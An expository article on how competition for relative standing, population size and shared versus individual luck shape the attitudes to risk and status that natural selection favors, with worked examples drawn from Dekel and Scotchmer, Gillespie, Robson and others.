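# Selection on relative fitness and evolved preferences for status and risk-taking

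## Basic ideas of risk, fitness and relative standing

An attitude to risk is a disposition to accept or refuse gambles. Economists have mostly taken such attitudes as given, but some economists and evolutionary biologists have tried to explain where they come from. A recurring idea in their work is that rivalry changes which gambles are worth taking. When reproduction, income or survival depends on how one ranks against others, a bet that gains nothing on average may still be worthwhile. They also ask whether a long history of such rivalry could have given people a taste for status, or for risk itself.

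A person can take a sure payoff of 1 or toss a fair coin for 0 or 2. Both options pay 1 on average, so someone who keeps the money and cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either. Now suppose ten people face this choice and only the one with the highest payoff wins a prize, with ties settled by a random draw. If the other nine take the sure 1, the tenth wins with probability 1/10 by doing the same and 1/2 by tossing the coin. If the other nine all toss, a sure 1 wins only when they all draw 0, which has probability 1/512, while tossing wins with probability 1/10. Tossing is also better when some of the others toss and some don't, so it is the better choice whatever they do, even though its average payoff is still 1. This is winner-take-all competition, the extreme form of rank-based competition, in which rewards depend on one's position in the order of payoffs. The coin's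 advantage depends on the number of rivals. With only one rival, the coin and the sure 1 each win half the time.

### Lotteries and the shape of utility

A lottery, or gamble, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A gamble is fair if its average outcome equals the stake, as when someone stakes 1 on the coin toss above.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and assumes that people choose the option with the highest average utility. Consider a choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a coin toss that pays 2 or 0. If a person's utility is the square root of the payoff, the sure payoff has utility 1 and the toss has an average utility of about 0.71, so the person refuses the toss. If utility is the square of the payoff, the toss averages 2 against 1, so the person accepts it. If utility equals the payoff,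 the two options tie, and the person is risk-neutral.

These people differ in the curvature of their utility. The toss offers an equal chance of gaining or losing one unit. If the slope of utility falls with wealth (concave utility), gaining a unit adds less utility than losing one removes, so the toss lowers expected utility. The toss raises expected utility if the slope rises with wealth (convex utility). Jensen's inequality extends this result to every fair gamble, which is why economists use "risk-averse" and "concave" almost interchangeably.

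Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared three plausible definitions of "riskier" for lotteries with the same average. One lottery is riskier than another if it equals the other plus noise that averages zero at every outcome, if it moves probability from the center to the tails, or if every risk-averse person likes it less. They proved that the three definitions agree. A change that makes a lottery riskier in this sense while keeping its average the same is called a mean-preserving spread. Turning the sure 1 into the coin toss is an example, and so is replacing the 2 in that toss with a second toss for 1 or 3.

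Variance, the measure of risk most people would use, gives a different ordering. Suppose one lottery pays 0 with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 2/3, and another pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4. Both average 2. The second has the larger variance (3 against 2), but a person with square-root utility prefers it because it always pays at least 1.

Two further concepts let us rank some lotteries while knowing very little about the person choosing. One lottery has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it offers at least as good a chance of exceeding any given level, and a better chance of exceeding some. For example, an even chance of 1 or 2 dominates an even chance of 0 or 2, and anyone who prefers more to less will prefer it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance* defines second-order stochastic dominance to mean that everyone who prefers more to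 less and is also risk-averse finds the dominant lottery at least as good. A sure 1 has second-order dominance over an even chance of 0 or 2. When two lotteries ranked this way have the same average, the dominated one is always a mean-preserving spread of the other. Many pairs can't be ranked by either criterion. For example, a risk-neutral person prefers an even chance of 0 or 3 to a sure 1, while the square-root person prefers the sure 1.

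These tools also explain the ten-person contest. When nine rivals hold a sure 1, any payoff below 1 is worth nothing to the tenth competitor, a payoff of exactly 1 is worth a tenth of the prize, and anything higher is worth all of it. The payment rule acts as a utility function that jumps just above 1, where the competitor stands. An observer who saw only the competitor's choice might wrongly infer a love of risk. If the same competitor instead held a sure 2 against those nine rivals, the same rule would make it foolish to accept any bet that could end at 1 or below.

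### From payoffs to offspring

Biologists keep score in descendants. The glossary of *Substitution load revisited*, a paper in population genetics, defines the absolute fitness of an adult as the expected number of its offspring that survive to adulthood. Relative fitness is that number divided by the population average. For organisms that reproduce without sex, *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* gives the standard rule for a type's expected share of the next generation:

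new share = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness).

Suppose two types each make up half of a population, and members of the first leave 3 surviving offspring each while members of the second leave 2. The average is 2.5, and the first type grows from 50% to 60% of the population. In a bad year the figures might be 0.9 and 0.6. The population then shrinks by a quarter, but the first type's share still rises to 60%. Absolute fitness predicts how many of a type there will be, which matters for extinction, while relative fitness, as *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* explains, predicts how a type's abundance changes compared with another's.

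Animals gamble directly for food, territory or mates, which then turn into offspring at some rate. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) describe this conversion with a function *f*, where resources *r* yield *f*(*r*) expected offspring. If each individual's luck is independent of the others', selection favors the type that chooses the gamble with the highest average *f*(*r*). This type therefore maximizes expected utility, with *f* as its utility function.

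Whether selection favors the gamble depends on the shape of *f*. Suppose one unit of food supports two surviving young and a second unit supports only one more. The sure unit then yields 2 offspring, while the coin toss for 0 or 2 units yields 1.5 on average, so selection favors refusing the toss. If instead an animal needs two units to breed at all, the sure unit yields no offspring and the toss yields some half the time, so selection favors accepting it. In both cases the toss averages one unit of food, the same as the sure option. An animal that appears to seek or avoid risk in food can therefore be risk-neutral about its number of offspring.

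### Individual luck and shared luck

That argument holds only if the risk is idiosyncratic, which means it is drawn separately for each individual. A chance meeting with a predator is an example. Aggregate risk, such as drought, affects all individuals of a type together.

The difference can be large. Let every member of a type leave either 1 or 4 offspring, with equal probability. If the draws are independent and the type is numerous, half its members do well in any generation, and the type multiplies by the average, 2.5. If a single draw settles the matter for everyone, good and bad generations alternate at random, and over a long stretch a typical pair of generations multiplies the type by 4 × 1, or 2 per generation. After ten generations one founder has about 9,500 descendants under individual luck and, in a typical history, about 1,000 under shared luck. The average over all possible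 histories is 9,500 in both cases, but under shared luck a few very fortunate histories account for most of it. In general, individual luck gives a long-run growth rate equal to the logarithm of the average, and shared luck gives the average of the logarithms, which is smaller. (The Kelly rule for betting rests on the same logarithm.)

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, retells an example from William Cooper and Robert Kaplan in which winters are snowy or clear with equal probability. In the extreme version, animals that turn white in the fall survive only snowy winters, and animals that stay dark survive only clear ones. A type that always turns white, or always stays dark, will eventually die out in the wrong kind of winter. A type whose members each choose a coat at random loses half its members every winter, but some always survive. Selection favors randomizing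 here because it replaces a risk shared by the whole type with independent risks to each member.

The penalty on shared risk is usual but not universal, and researchers dispute how general it is. Robson and Robalino discuss a model by Robatto and Szentes (2013) in which births and deaths occur continuously, at rates that do not depend on age, and the penalty disappears. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, put age back into the model. When risk is individual, only the average rate of fertility or mortality matters. The effect of shared risk depends on the kind of risk and the age it affects, and under some conditions shared risk to fertility at young ages even speeds growth.

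Some experimental evidence suggests that people dislike shared luck. In an experiment by Oprea and Robalino (2024), subjects chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for each box if the laser missed and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25, and subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. They stacked fewer when 30 other people faced the same laser with the same stack. The extra caution also appeared when the others had already chosen their own stacks, so it was probably not just reluctance to gamble on other people's behalf. It disappeared when the experimenters reversed the correlation, so that a shot that hit the others tended to miss the subject. The effect was statistically significant but small. In the shared-stack version, the exponent of the fitted utility function fell by about 0.012 from 0.738. Thirty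 laboratory subjects are also very different from an ancestral population, so the result is better evidence that such a taste exists than of how it arose.

### How selection can choose a preference

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, offer one way to define what it means for selection to favor an attitude to risk. They treat a preference as only a rule for choosing among the available options. Each type in their model always picks a particular lottery from a fixed menu, and children inherit the rule, through genes or by copying their parents. Rules that lead to more offspring become more common. When the share of the population that picks a given lottery tends to 1, they call that lottery selected and interpret it as the population's preference for that menu.

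This argument leaves out feelings and calculation, which is a strength because it then applies to bees as well as people. Its weakness is the range of choices it can cover. Selection can settle what to do about choices that come up often, but Dekel and Scotchmer concede that it cannot work on every menu of options if there are infinitely many menus (they suggest that coarse senses may reduce the number that matters). Anyone who uses such a model to explain how people trade shares has to assume that an old rule carries over to a new kind of choice.

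Robson argues that selection left creatures wanting food or standing, rather than offspring as such, because offspring are too few to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example in which option A yields 1 offspring with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3, and option B has these odds reversed. An individual who tries each option once, keeps whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B a third of the time. That individual's final choice yields about 1.56 offspring on average, against 1.67 for one with a built-in liking for A. If the two types start in equal numbers and this gap recurs every generation, those with the built-in liking will outnumber the others by about four to one after twenty generations.

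Robson and Robalino also show that when the environment varies and gives some sign of its state, a type that adjusts its gambles to that sign outgrows any type that always takes the same gamble. So an evolved attitude to risk could easily be cautious in one setting and bold in another.

### Three claims about relative standing

"Selection acts on relative fitness", "people care about rank" and "competition rewards rank" are three separate claims. The first is about how types' shares of a population change, and it holds even for plants on separate hillsides that never compete for anything. The second is about psychology. It says that people's utility rises with status, meaning the fraction of the population they outrank in wealth or consumption. The third is about the rules that determine who gets prizes, jobs or mates, and a person can live under such rules without caring about rank for its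 own sake. Robson describes a model by Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite in which people have ordinary selfish tastes and pursue relative wealth only because it brings a better match in marriage.

None of the three makes anyone risk-loving by itself. Take relative fitness. In a large population with independent risks, one individual's luck barely moves the average, so dividing by the average changes nothing and the type with the most expected offspring spreads. If extra food brings ever fewer extra young, that type is cautious about food. (In a small population an individual's own draw does move the average, and the calculation changes.)

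Caring about rank can make people cautious too. Suppose someone has wealth 3, and of nine others, eight have 2.5 and one has 10. If this person takes a fair bet of one unit and wins, they have 4 and still rank second. If they lose, they have 2 and rank last. A person who cares only about rank will turn the bet down.

Even a winner-take-all contest can favor the safer option. Dekel and Scotchmer compare a sure payoff of 1 with a lottery that yields 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 1/4 with probability 2/3. Both have a mean of 1, so the lottery is a mean-preserving spread of the sure payoff. If one of two competitors takes the sure payoff and the other takes the lottery, the first wins with probability 2/3. But against nine rivals who all take the sure payoff, a competitor wins with probability 1/3 by taking the lottery and 1/10 by taking the sure payoff.

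## When relative fitness changes the risk attitude that selection favors

When the population is large and each individual's luck is independent, dividing by the population average does not change which gambles selection favors. Suppose a million animals each leave one surviving offspring, except for a mutant with an inherited habit that leaves 0 or 3 with equal probability. The mutant's luck can move the population average by at most about two millionths, and its type tends to spread because it averages 1.5 offspring. Lehmann and Balloux (2007), in *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations*, attribute this to the law of large numbers, which keeps the total number of offspring from many competitors nearly constant.

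A lone mutant may still die out before its average can matter, and the one above leaves no offspring half the time. In general, the chance that a helpful new mutation survives this early stage is proportional to its average advantage divided by the variance in number of descendants. *E. coli* bacteria provide some evidence that this variance can evolve. *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations* used genetic barcodes to track how lineages fluctuated in two long-running laboratory populations. The variance in descendants diverged between the populations after about 2,000 generations, which generally made a given beneficial mutation about twice as likely to establish itself in one as in the other. The divergence could be a by-product of other changes, so it doesn't show that selection acted on variance directly.

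Relative and absolute fitness therefore rank gambles in the same order if the population is large and well mixed, luck is independent across individuals, and nobody's choice affects the offspring of rivals. The rankings can differ when one of these conditions fails.

### Small populations punish variance

Suppose a habitat has room for ten adults, and ten competitors win places in proportion to their payoffs. Nine have a payoff of 1. The tenth can also take 1, which earns one place on average, or toss a coin for 0 or 2. If it wins the toss, it has 2 of the 11 units and gets 1.82 places on average. Otherwise it gets none. The toss is therefore worth 0.91 places, slightly less than the safe option. With *N* competitors for *N* places, the toss is worth *N*/(*N* + 1) places.

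The loss arises because a competitor that wins the toss also increases the total its payoff is divided by. Winning raises its share from 10% to 18.2%, a gain of 8.2 points, while losing lowers it by 10 points. A competitor's share is concave in its own payoff, like the utility function of a risk-averse person.

The population geneticist John Gillespie worked out the general result in the 1970s. Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, states it as

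effective fitness = mean − variance ÷ *N*.

Here the average number of offspring is close to 1, and the variance is within-generation variance, which comes from independent luck among individuals in the same generation. The coin has a variance of 1, so with ten competitors the formula gives 0.90, close to the exact 0.91. Population size can also determine which of two types wins. A type with a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 2 beats a steady type with a mean of 1 only if the population exceeds 40.

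Gillespie assumed a well-mixed population of constant size, and his result also depends on what kind of luck produces the variance. Lehmann and Balloux show that the penalty vanishes if the number of young follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when it results from many small, independent chances. The penalty returns when many young die together. If clutches are large and half of all nests lose their whole clutch, the variance relative to the mean is about the same as in the coin toss.

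Even where the penalty exists, chance can easily hide it. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in populations with fluctuating size* (2019), drift, the random change in types' shares, dominates selection when a type's advantage multiplied by *N* is below 1. Gillespie's penalty is the difference in variance divided by *N*, so multiplying it by *N* leaves only that difference. For the coin against the sure payoff, the difference is about 1, which is at the boundary. This holds for any population size, because a smaller population strengthens drift and selection against variance by the same factor.

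Lehmann and Balloux point out that small groups also favor positive skew, a long tail of good outcomes. A lottery that yields 3 with probability 1/5 and 0.5 otherwise has the same mean and variance as the coin, but in the ten-competitor example the lottery is worth 0.92 places and the coin 0.91. The lottery does better because it never yields 0, and a competitor's share falls fastest when its yield is near zero.

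### Competition among neighbors

Most natural populations are large, but Gillespie's penalty can still matter in them because many animals compete mainly with their neighbors. Lehmann and Balloux model a very large population divided into groups of *N* adults, with a fraction *m* of the young moving to other groups. If the young compete for places before they move, the penalty is the variance (relative to the squared mean) divided by the group size *N*, and the size of the whole population doesn't affect it. If they move first and compete afterward, the penalty is reduced to (1 − *m*)² times that amount.

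The square appears because a parent's luck matters only where its young compete with one another. Two siblings both stay home with probability (1 − *m*)², and the young that leave scatter over so many groups that they hardly affect the competition in any of them. With groups of 20 and half the young moving, the penalty falls from 1/20 of the relative variance to 1/80. Shpak and Proulx (2006) had found the same dependence on migration. Lehmann and Balloux add that a cautious parent that gives up some offspring on average leaves more room for its relatives' young, which makes caution less of a disadvantage.

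### The same coin under different rules

So far, competitors have won places in proportion to their payoffs. Suppose instead that the competitor with the highest payoff takes all *N* places, as in the ten-person contest for a prize. Against rivals who all play safe, a competitor who flips the coin wins *N*/2 places on average, while one who also plays safe wins one on average, so flipping the coin is better whenever *N* is above 2.

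Rewards for rank can also produce the opposite result. Suppose the competitor with the lowest payoff gets nothing and the others share the places equally. The mutant then gets *N*/(*N* − 1) places if it wins the toss and none if it loses. The table gives its relative fitness under all three rules. A value of 1 means the coin toss is as good as playing safe.

| Competitors | Places follow payoff shares | Top payoff takes all | All but the last share equally |
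|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 50 | 0.51 |

The gamble and the rivals are the same in every column. Under a rule based on rank, a competitor's reward changes only when it passes a rival or a rival passes it. If the prize lies just above the pack, the reward curves upward around the safe payoff, and risk pays. If the danger lies just below the pack, the reward curves downward and risk is a mistake. It is therefore the rule of competition that determines which attitude to risk selection favors. (These figures are for a single gambler among safe rivals. As gamblers spread they start to face one another, and the advantage changes.)

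Share-based competition can also favor gambling if the number of offspring rises steeply enough with food. Suppose one unit of food yields one offspring, and places go to competitors in proportion to their offspring. Among ten competitors, the toss of 0 or 2 units beats the sure unit only if 2 units yield more than 2.25 offspring. The threshold is four offspring among three competitors and barely more than two in a very large population. With only two competitors, no yield is high enough, because even a mutant that took every place when it won would only break even.

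### Harming rivals

A competitor can also raise its share by making its rivals worse off. Suppose four animals have 10 units of food each, and one of them can give up 1 unit to destroy 5 of a rival's. It ends up with 9 units out of 34, which raises its share from 25% to 26.5%. In a group of ten, the same act would leave it with 9 units out of 94 and lower its share from 10% to 9.6%. In general, an act that costs the actor *c* and a rival *h* raises the actor's share if

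*h* > *c*(*N* − 1).

In a large population almost all of the benefit goes to bystanders, so harming a rival rarely pays.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, built this effect into evolutionary game theory. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant cannot displace once everyone else uses it. In an infinite population, such a strategy only has to do well for its user. Schaffer showed that in a finite population, selection also favors lowering competitors' payoffs, and more strongly the smaller the population is.

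William Hamilton, the biologist who founded the theory of kin selection, had reached a similar conclusion by thinking about genes. If one measures genetic similarity against the average of the whole population, including the actor, everyone else is slightly less similar to the actor than average. In a well-mixed population, their relatedness to the actor is −1/(*N* − 1). Hamilton's rule weights each effect on another individual by relatedness, so harm to a negatively related rival counts as a gain. This gives the same threshold as above.

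Biologists disagree about whether to call this spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that harming rivals indiscriminately is selfish, because the actor's own offspring fill some of the freed places and more of them survive. True spite leaves the actor with fewer surviving offspring, and they show that it can evolve only if the actor aims the harm at less related individuals, so that closer relatives benefit. Both ways of counting predict the same behavior. Patel and colleagues apply their argument to "super-territories", territories larger than the owner needs. In their model the stable size is 1/(*aN*), where *a* is the fertility lost per extra unit of territory, so doubling the population halves the size.

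Their argument also shows when the choice between relative and absolute fitness is only a choice about how to count offspring. In a population of constant size, the average adult leaves exactly one offspring that reaches adulthood, so relative and absolute fitness are identical if one counts offspring after competition. An animal that harms a rival may produce fewer young but have more that survive to adulthood.

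Spite can even spread because cooperation is valuable. Heydon (2023), in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*, analyzes a model by Forber and Smead in which prosocial individuals give each partner a benefit *b*, while spiteful ones give up an amount *a* to withhold it. The partner of a spiteful individual gets 1, minus *a* if it is spiteful too. Selection favors spite when *b* > *a*(*N* − 1) + 1, where *N* is the population size. If *a* is 0.1, *b* must exceed 3.4 in a population of 25 and 10.9 in one of 100. A larger benefit makes withholding it more harmful, which can lead selection to favor spite. This result depends on individuals not interacting with themselves, so that a prosocial individual has one fewer prosocial partner than a spiteful one has. Heydon finds that selection favors spite less readily if spiteful individuals also hurt each other when they meet, or if prosocial pairs gain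 something extra. Population size also matters in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. The simulations in *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) produced less spite in larger populations when selection was strong.

Spite can matter in a large population if individuals compare themselves only with the rivals they meet. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which a type spreads when it gets a higher payoff than its opponents in pairwise encounters. Selection then favors an act that lowers one's own payoff by 1 if it lowers the opponent's by more than 1, as in a population of two. In weaker versions of the model, the opponent's payoff has only a fraction β of the weight of one's own. Setting β to 1/(*N* − 1) gives the threshold for spite in a population of *N*.

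All these calculations take population size as given. If it can change, a trait may raise its bearers' share while shrinking the population. In the simulations of *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations* (2019), spite could evolve reliably even though it made extinction significantly more likely. In the model of *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection* (2016), chance can help cooperators because they increase the number of individuals that the environment can support. Larger populations fluctuate less and are harder to invade, so cooperators can beat cheats that would win if chance played no part.

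### When a whole type shares its luck

Shared luck carries a much larger penalty than individual luck. If a type's average number of offspring varies slightly between generations around a mean of 1, its long-run growth factor is about 1 minus half the variance. Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024) derive this approximation in *Navigating Uncertainty*, and it applies for any population size. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty is 0.02. Gillespie's penalty for the same amount of independent luck in a population of 1,000 is 0.00004, which is 500 times smaller.

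Even a weak correlation can therefore matter more than independent luck in a large population. If the luck of any two members of a type has correlation ρ, the variance of the average over *n* members is the individual variance multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*. With 1,000 members and a correlation of only 0.01, shared luck contributes about ten times as much as independent luck.

*Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which one individual at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and fitness is an exponential function of payoff. Random shocks that change every payoff equally do not affect the competition between types, but shocks that affect one type more than another tend to help the rarer type. Suppose a type makes up 10% of the population, and a shock is equally likely to double or halve its fitness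 relative to the other type. Its chance of supplying the next parent becomes 18.2% or 5.3%, which averages 11.7%, while the other type's average chance falls from 90% to 88.3%. This advantage for the rarer type can be strong enough to keep some cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by not cooperating.

The advantage of being rare depends on how payoffs turn into fitness. In this example, gains and losses of equal size in payoff double or halve relative fitness, which raises its average to 1.25. If the shock instead multiplied relative fitness by 1.5 or 0.5, the average would stay at 1, and the type at 10% would supply the next parent only 9.8% of the time, so its share would slowly shrink. The type takes the same kind of payoff risk in both cases, so anyone who says that selection favors or disfavors variance has to specify whether they mean variance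 in payoff or in fitness.

Calvo and colleagues show how much this distinction can matter. In their model, a single mutant enters a population of residents with a steady payoff of 0. The mutant's payoff depends on which of two environments prevails, and all its descendants receive the same payoff at any given time. When a mutant and a resident compete to reproduce, the mutant's chance of winning is an S-shaped function of its payoff. A mutant with a steady payoff of −1 wins 27% of these contests and has practically no chance of taking over a population of 100. If the payoff is instead −7 or 5 with equal probability, which also averages −1, the mutant wins just under half its contests on average, because the S-curve is convex where payoffs are low. By their formulas, its chance of taking over is then about 0.5% if the environment changes constantly, compared with 1% for a mutant identical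 to the residents. If the environment almost never changes, the chance rises to about 50%, since the mutant can take over whenever it arrives in its good environment.

A mutant that is better than the residents on average has less reason to gamble. In the almost unchanging environment, a steady payoff of 1 gives it a 63% chance of taking over, compared with about 50% for a gamble with equal chances of −5 and 7. Calvo and colleagues find the same general pattern at intermediate speeds of change, where inferior mutants can gain by gambling and superior ones by playing safe. When the environment changes very fast, only average fitness matters, so a variable payoff helps or harms a mutant only through its effect on that average.

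The risk attitude that selection favors also depends on how many gambles an animal takes before it reproduces. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, compare a safe option that yields 1.8 with a variable one that yields 0.2 or 3.8, for an average of 2. If each animal's luck is independent and the population is large, selection favors the variable option because its average is higher. If all animals of a type share a single draw per lifetime, the variable option's typical growth factor is about 0.87 per generation, far below 1.8, so selection favors the safe option. With more draws per lifetime, good and bad luck partly cancel before the animal breeds. Even when the type shares every draw, the two options are about equal at five draws, and the variable one is better at ten. A type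 could therefore evolve to take risks with its daily meals but play safe with the timing of its one breeding attempt.

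## Selection when the winner takes all the offspring

Most of the examples so far have put one gambler among safe rivals. If gambling helps gamblers reproduce, they multiply and start to meet one another, so a mutant's early success doesn't determine the population's final makeup. This matters for an old conjecture that winner-take-all contests, such as fights for mates or races for a patent, drive everyone but risk-takers extinct. Dekel and Scotchmer analyzed the long-run outcome and found that the conjecture is only partly right.

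### Contests in random groups

The main model has an infinite population in which each player inherits one lottery from a fixed menu. In each generation, the players form random groups of size *m*, and each player independently draws an outcome from their lottery. The player with the highest outcome in a group has *m* offspring, who all inherit that player's lottery, and the others have none. A random draw settles ties.

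Because there are infinitely many groups, luck cancels out, so a type's share of the next generation is the chance that one of its players wins, averaged over all the groups. Under this kind of rule, which biologists call replicator dynamics, types that do better than average become more common and the others become rarer.

Three lotteries from the paper, all with a mean of 1, show how the model works.

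| Lottery | Outcomes | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| G | 1 for certain | 0 |
| F | 0 with probability 1/3, 1.5 with probability 2/3 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.25 with probability 2/3, 2.5 with probability 1/3 | 1.125 |

Suppose half the players hold F, half hold G, and they meet in pairs. A quarter of the pairs are all F, a quarter are all G, and half are mixed. F wins a mixed pair whenever it draws 1.5, which has probability 2/3. F's share of the next generation is 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 58%. F has the same advantage in every generation, so G eventually disappears.

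Here the gamblers win, since F beats G. But G beats H in pairs, as in the earlier comparison of these two lotteries, and H beats F with probability 5/9. H wins whenever it draws 2.5 (probability 1/3), and also when it draws 0.25 and F draws 0 (probability 2/9). The three lotteries therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Variance can't explain this, since H has the most variance but loses to G, which has none, and beats F, which is in between. In a pair, all that matters is how often one player's draw exceeds the other's, not by how much.

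If all three types are present, there is one mixture in which none of them grows: 3/7 F, 3/7 H and 1/7 G. Dekel and Scotchmer did not check whether this mixture is stable, and in their model it is not. The product of F's share cubed, H's share cubed and G's share is largest at this mixture. From any other mixture of the three, the product falls every generation, so the shares swing more and more widely. In a finite population, chance would sooner or later eliminate one type during such a swing. The stronger of the remaining two would then tend to take over, so the attitude to risk that survived would depend on which type died out first.

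### What it takes to be selected

Dekel and Scotchmer call a lottery favored if its players win more than their share in every possible mixed group. In a group of *m* where *k* players hold the lottery and the rest hold something else, this means the chance that one of the *k* wins must exceed *k*/*m*.

A favored lottery always takes over. If its players win more than their share in every mixed group, its share of the population rises each generation and can't settle anywhere below 1.

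A lottery is favored over any lottery it first-order dominates. If all *m* players held the dominant lottery, one of any *k* players would win with probability *k*/*m*, and giving the other *m* − *k* a worse lottery raises that chance. So selection in random groups at least produces players who prefer more to less. It does not always produce players who prefer more risk, since G is favored over H in pairs.

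### Larger groups

The contest between G and H changes as the group grows. A G player wins only if every H player in the group draws 0.25. With *k* H players and at least one G player, the chance that an H player wins is 1 − (2/3)ᵏ. The table shows how a lone G player does in a group of H players, and how a lone H player does in a group of G players, where 1 offspring means breaking even.

| Group size | Offspring of a lone H among Gs | Offspring of a lone G among Hs | Long-run result |
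|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | G takes over |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 | G takes over |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.19 | About 72% H and 28% G |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.99 | H takes over |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.26 | H takes over |

In groups of three, a lone H player wins a third of the time, which is its fair share, but two H players in the same group win only 5/9 of the time between them, less than their two-thirds share. In groups of four, each type can invade the other, so both survive. In groups of five, H is slightly favored. The last G players leave 0.99 offspring each on average, so they take a long time to disappear.

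As groups grow, a lone gambler's chance of winning stays at 1/3, while the fair share it has to beat, 1/*m*, shrinks. A lone safe player wins only if all *m* − 1 gamblers fail, and the probability of that falls much faster than 1/*m*.

The cycle among the three lotteries also disappears. Selection favors F over G and H over F at every group size. In groups of five or more it also favors H over G, so the lotteries rank in the order of their best outcomes, which are 2.5 for H, 1.5 for F and 1 for G.

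### Tail dominance

Dekel and Scotchmer generalize this order. One lottery tail-dominates another if there is some level it is more likely to exceed, and it is at least as likely to exceed every higher level. When both lotteries have finitely many outcomes, the one with the higher best outcome tail-dominates. If their best outcomes are equal, the one more likely to reach that outcome tail-dominates, and if those chances are also equal, the comparison moves down to the next outcome. A person with these preferences would act like an expected-utility maximizer for whom the best outcome is worth vastly more than the second best, and the second best vastly more than the third.

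A mean-preserving spread with finitely many outcomes always tail-dominates the lottery it was made from. (Dekel and Scotchmer state this for every lottery that another second-order dominates, but it requires equal means. A sure 2 second-order dominates a sure 1, and the sure 1 obviously has no better tail.)

Their main result is that if one lottery on the menu tail-dominates all the others, it takes over once the groups are large enough. The proof uses the fact that the winning draw in a large group is almost certain to be very high. In that region the tail-dominant lottery is more likely to exceed any given level, so the argument for first-order dominance applies. Lower outcomes matter only when nobody draws a high one, and the chance of that falls quickly as the group grows.

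This is a stronger taste than a liking for fair gambles. If H's top outcome were 1.01 instead of 2.5, every number in the table above would be the same, because 1.01 still beats 1. The lottery would then have a mean of about 0.5, but it would still displace the sure 1 in groups of five. Its players would average about half the sure payoff and have no fewer offspring, because every group leaves *m* offspring however poor its members are.

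However, a long shot that beats safe rivals with probability *p* can invade only if the group size *m* is greater than 1/*p*. In groups of ten, a fair lottery that pays ten times the stake or more therefore cannot invade a population of safe players. A lottery that pays 2 with probability 1/10 and nothing otherwise can invade a population of players who take a sure 1 if groups have 11 members, but it doesn't take over completely until groups reach 35.

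For any group size, some tail-dominant lotteries lose. For example, a lottery that pays 0 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.499 and 1.001 with probability 0.001 tail-dominates a sure 1, but a lone player who holds it does worse than the safe players unless the group has more than 501 members. If the top outcome were rarer, the group would have to be larger. The theorem therefore predicts a preference only on menus where the tails differ enough to matter in groups of the given size.

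### One contest for the whole population

The second model, called playing the field, is the most extreme contest. All *n* players compete at once, and a single winner fathers the entire next generation. Without mutation, everyone would be of one type after a single round, so each offspring has a small chance of switching to the other lottery. The outcome of interest is how much of the time the population consists of each type.

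Dekel and Scotchmer compare a lottery that pays 1 or 2 with equal probability and one that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Anyone who prefers more to less would choose the first. When contests take place within random groups, the first lottery takes over, as first-order dominance requires. When the whole population plays one contest, each lottery prevails about half the time.

The reason is that both types have the same top outcome, 2. With 20 players, the chance that nobody draws 2 is less than one in a million. In almost every generation, several players tie at 2 and a random draw picks the winner. Both types are equally likely to reach that draw, so the difference between 1 and 0 almost never matters. When a mutant wins, nearly the whole population changes type and stays that way until a mutant of the other type wins. If one offspring in a thousand mutates, the population changes type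 about once in a thousand generations.

In random groups, the same rare event, in which nobody draws 2, happens somewhere in every generation. With groups of ten, it happens in one group out of 1,024. The 1-or-2 players win every such group that includes at least one of them, while ties in the other groups favor neither type and cancel out. The advantage is tiny, and it takes about 4,000 generations to raise their share from 50% to 99%, but it always works in the same direction. The contrast arises because many separate contests average out the luck of ties, while a single contest passes that luck on to everyone. Dekel and Scotchmer argue that neither mutation nor the finite population explains it.

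To be guaranteed selection here, a lottery needs a property called strong tail dominance, which means that it sometimes yields more than the other lottery ever can. H has this advantage over G. Suppose there are 100 players and one offspring in 2,000 mutates. A population of G players turns into one of H players after about 60 generations on average, because an H mutant appears every 20 generations or so and wins a third of the time. The reverse requires a G mutant to appear when all 99 H players draw 0.25, which has a probability below one in 10¹⁷. The theorem states this result precisely for the limit in which the population grows and the mutation rate falls so that the expected number of mutants per generation settles at a small constant. The smaller that constant, the closer the strongly tail-dominant lottery comes to prevailing all the time.

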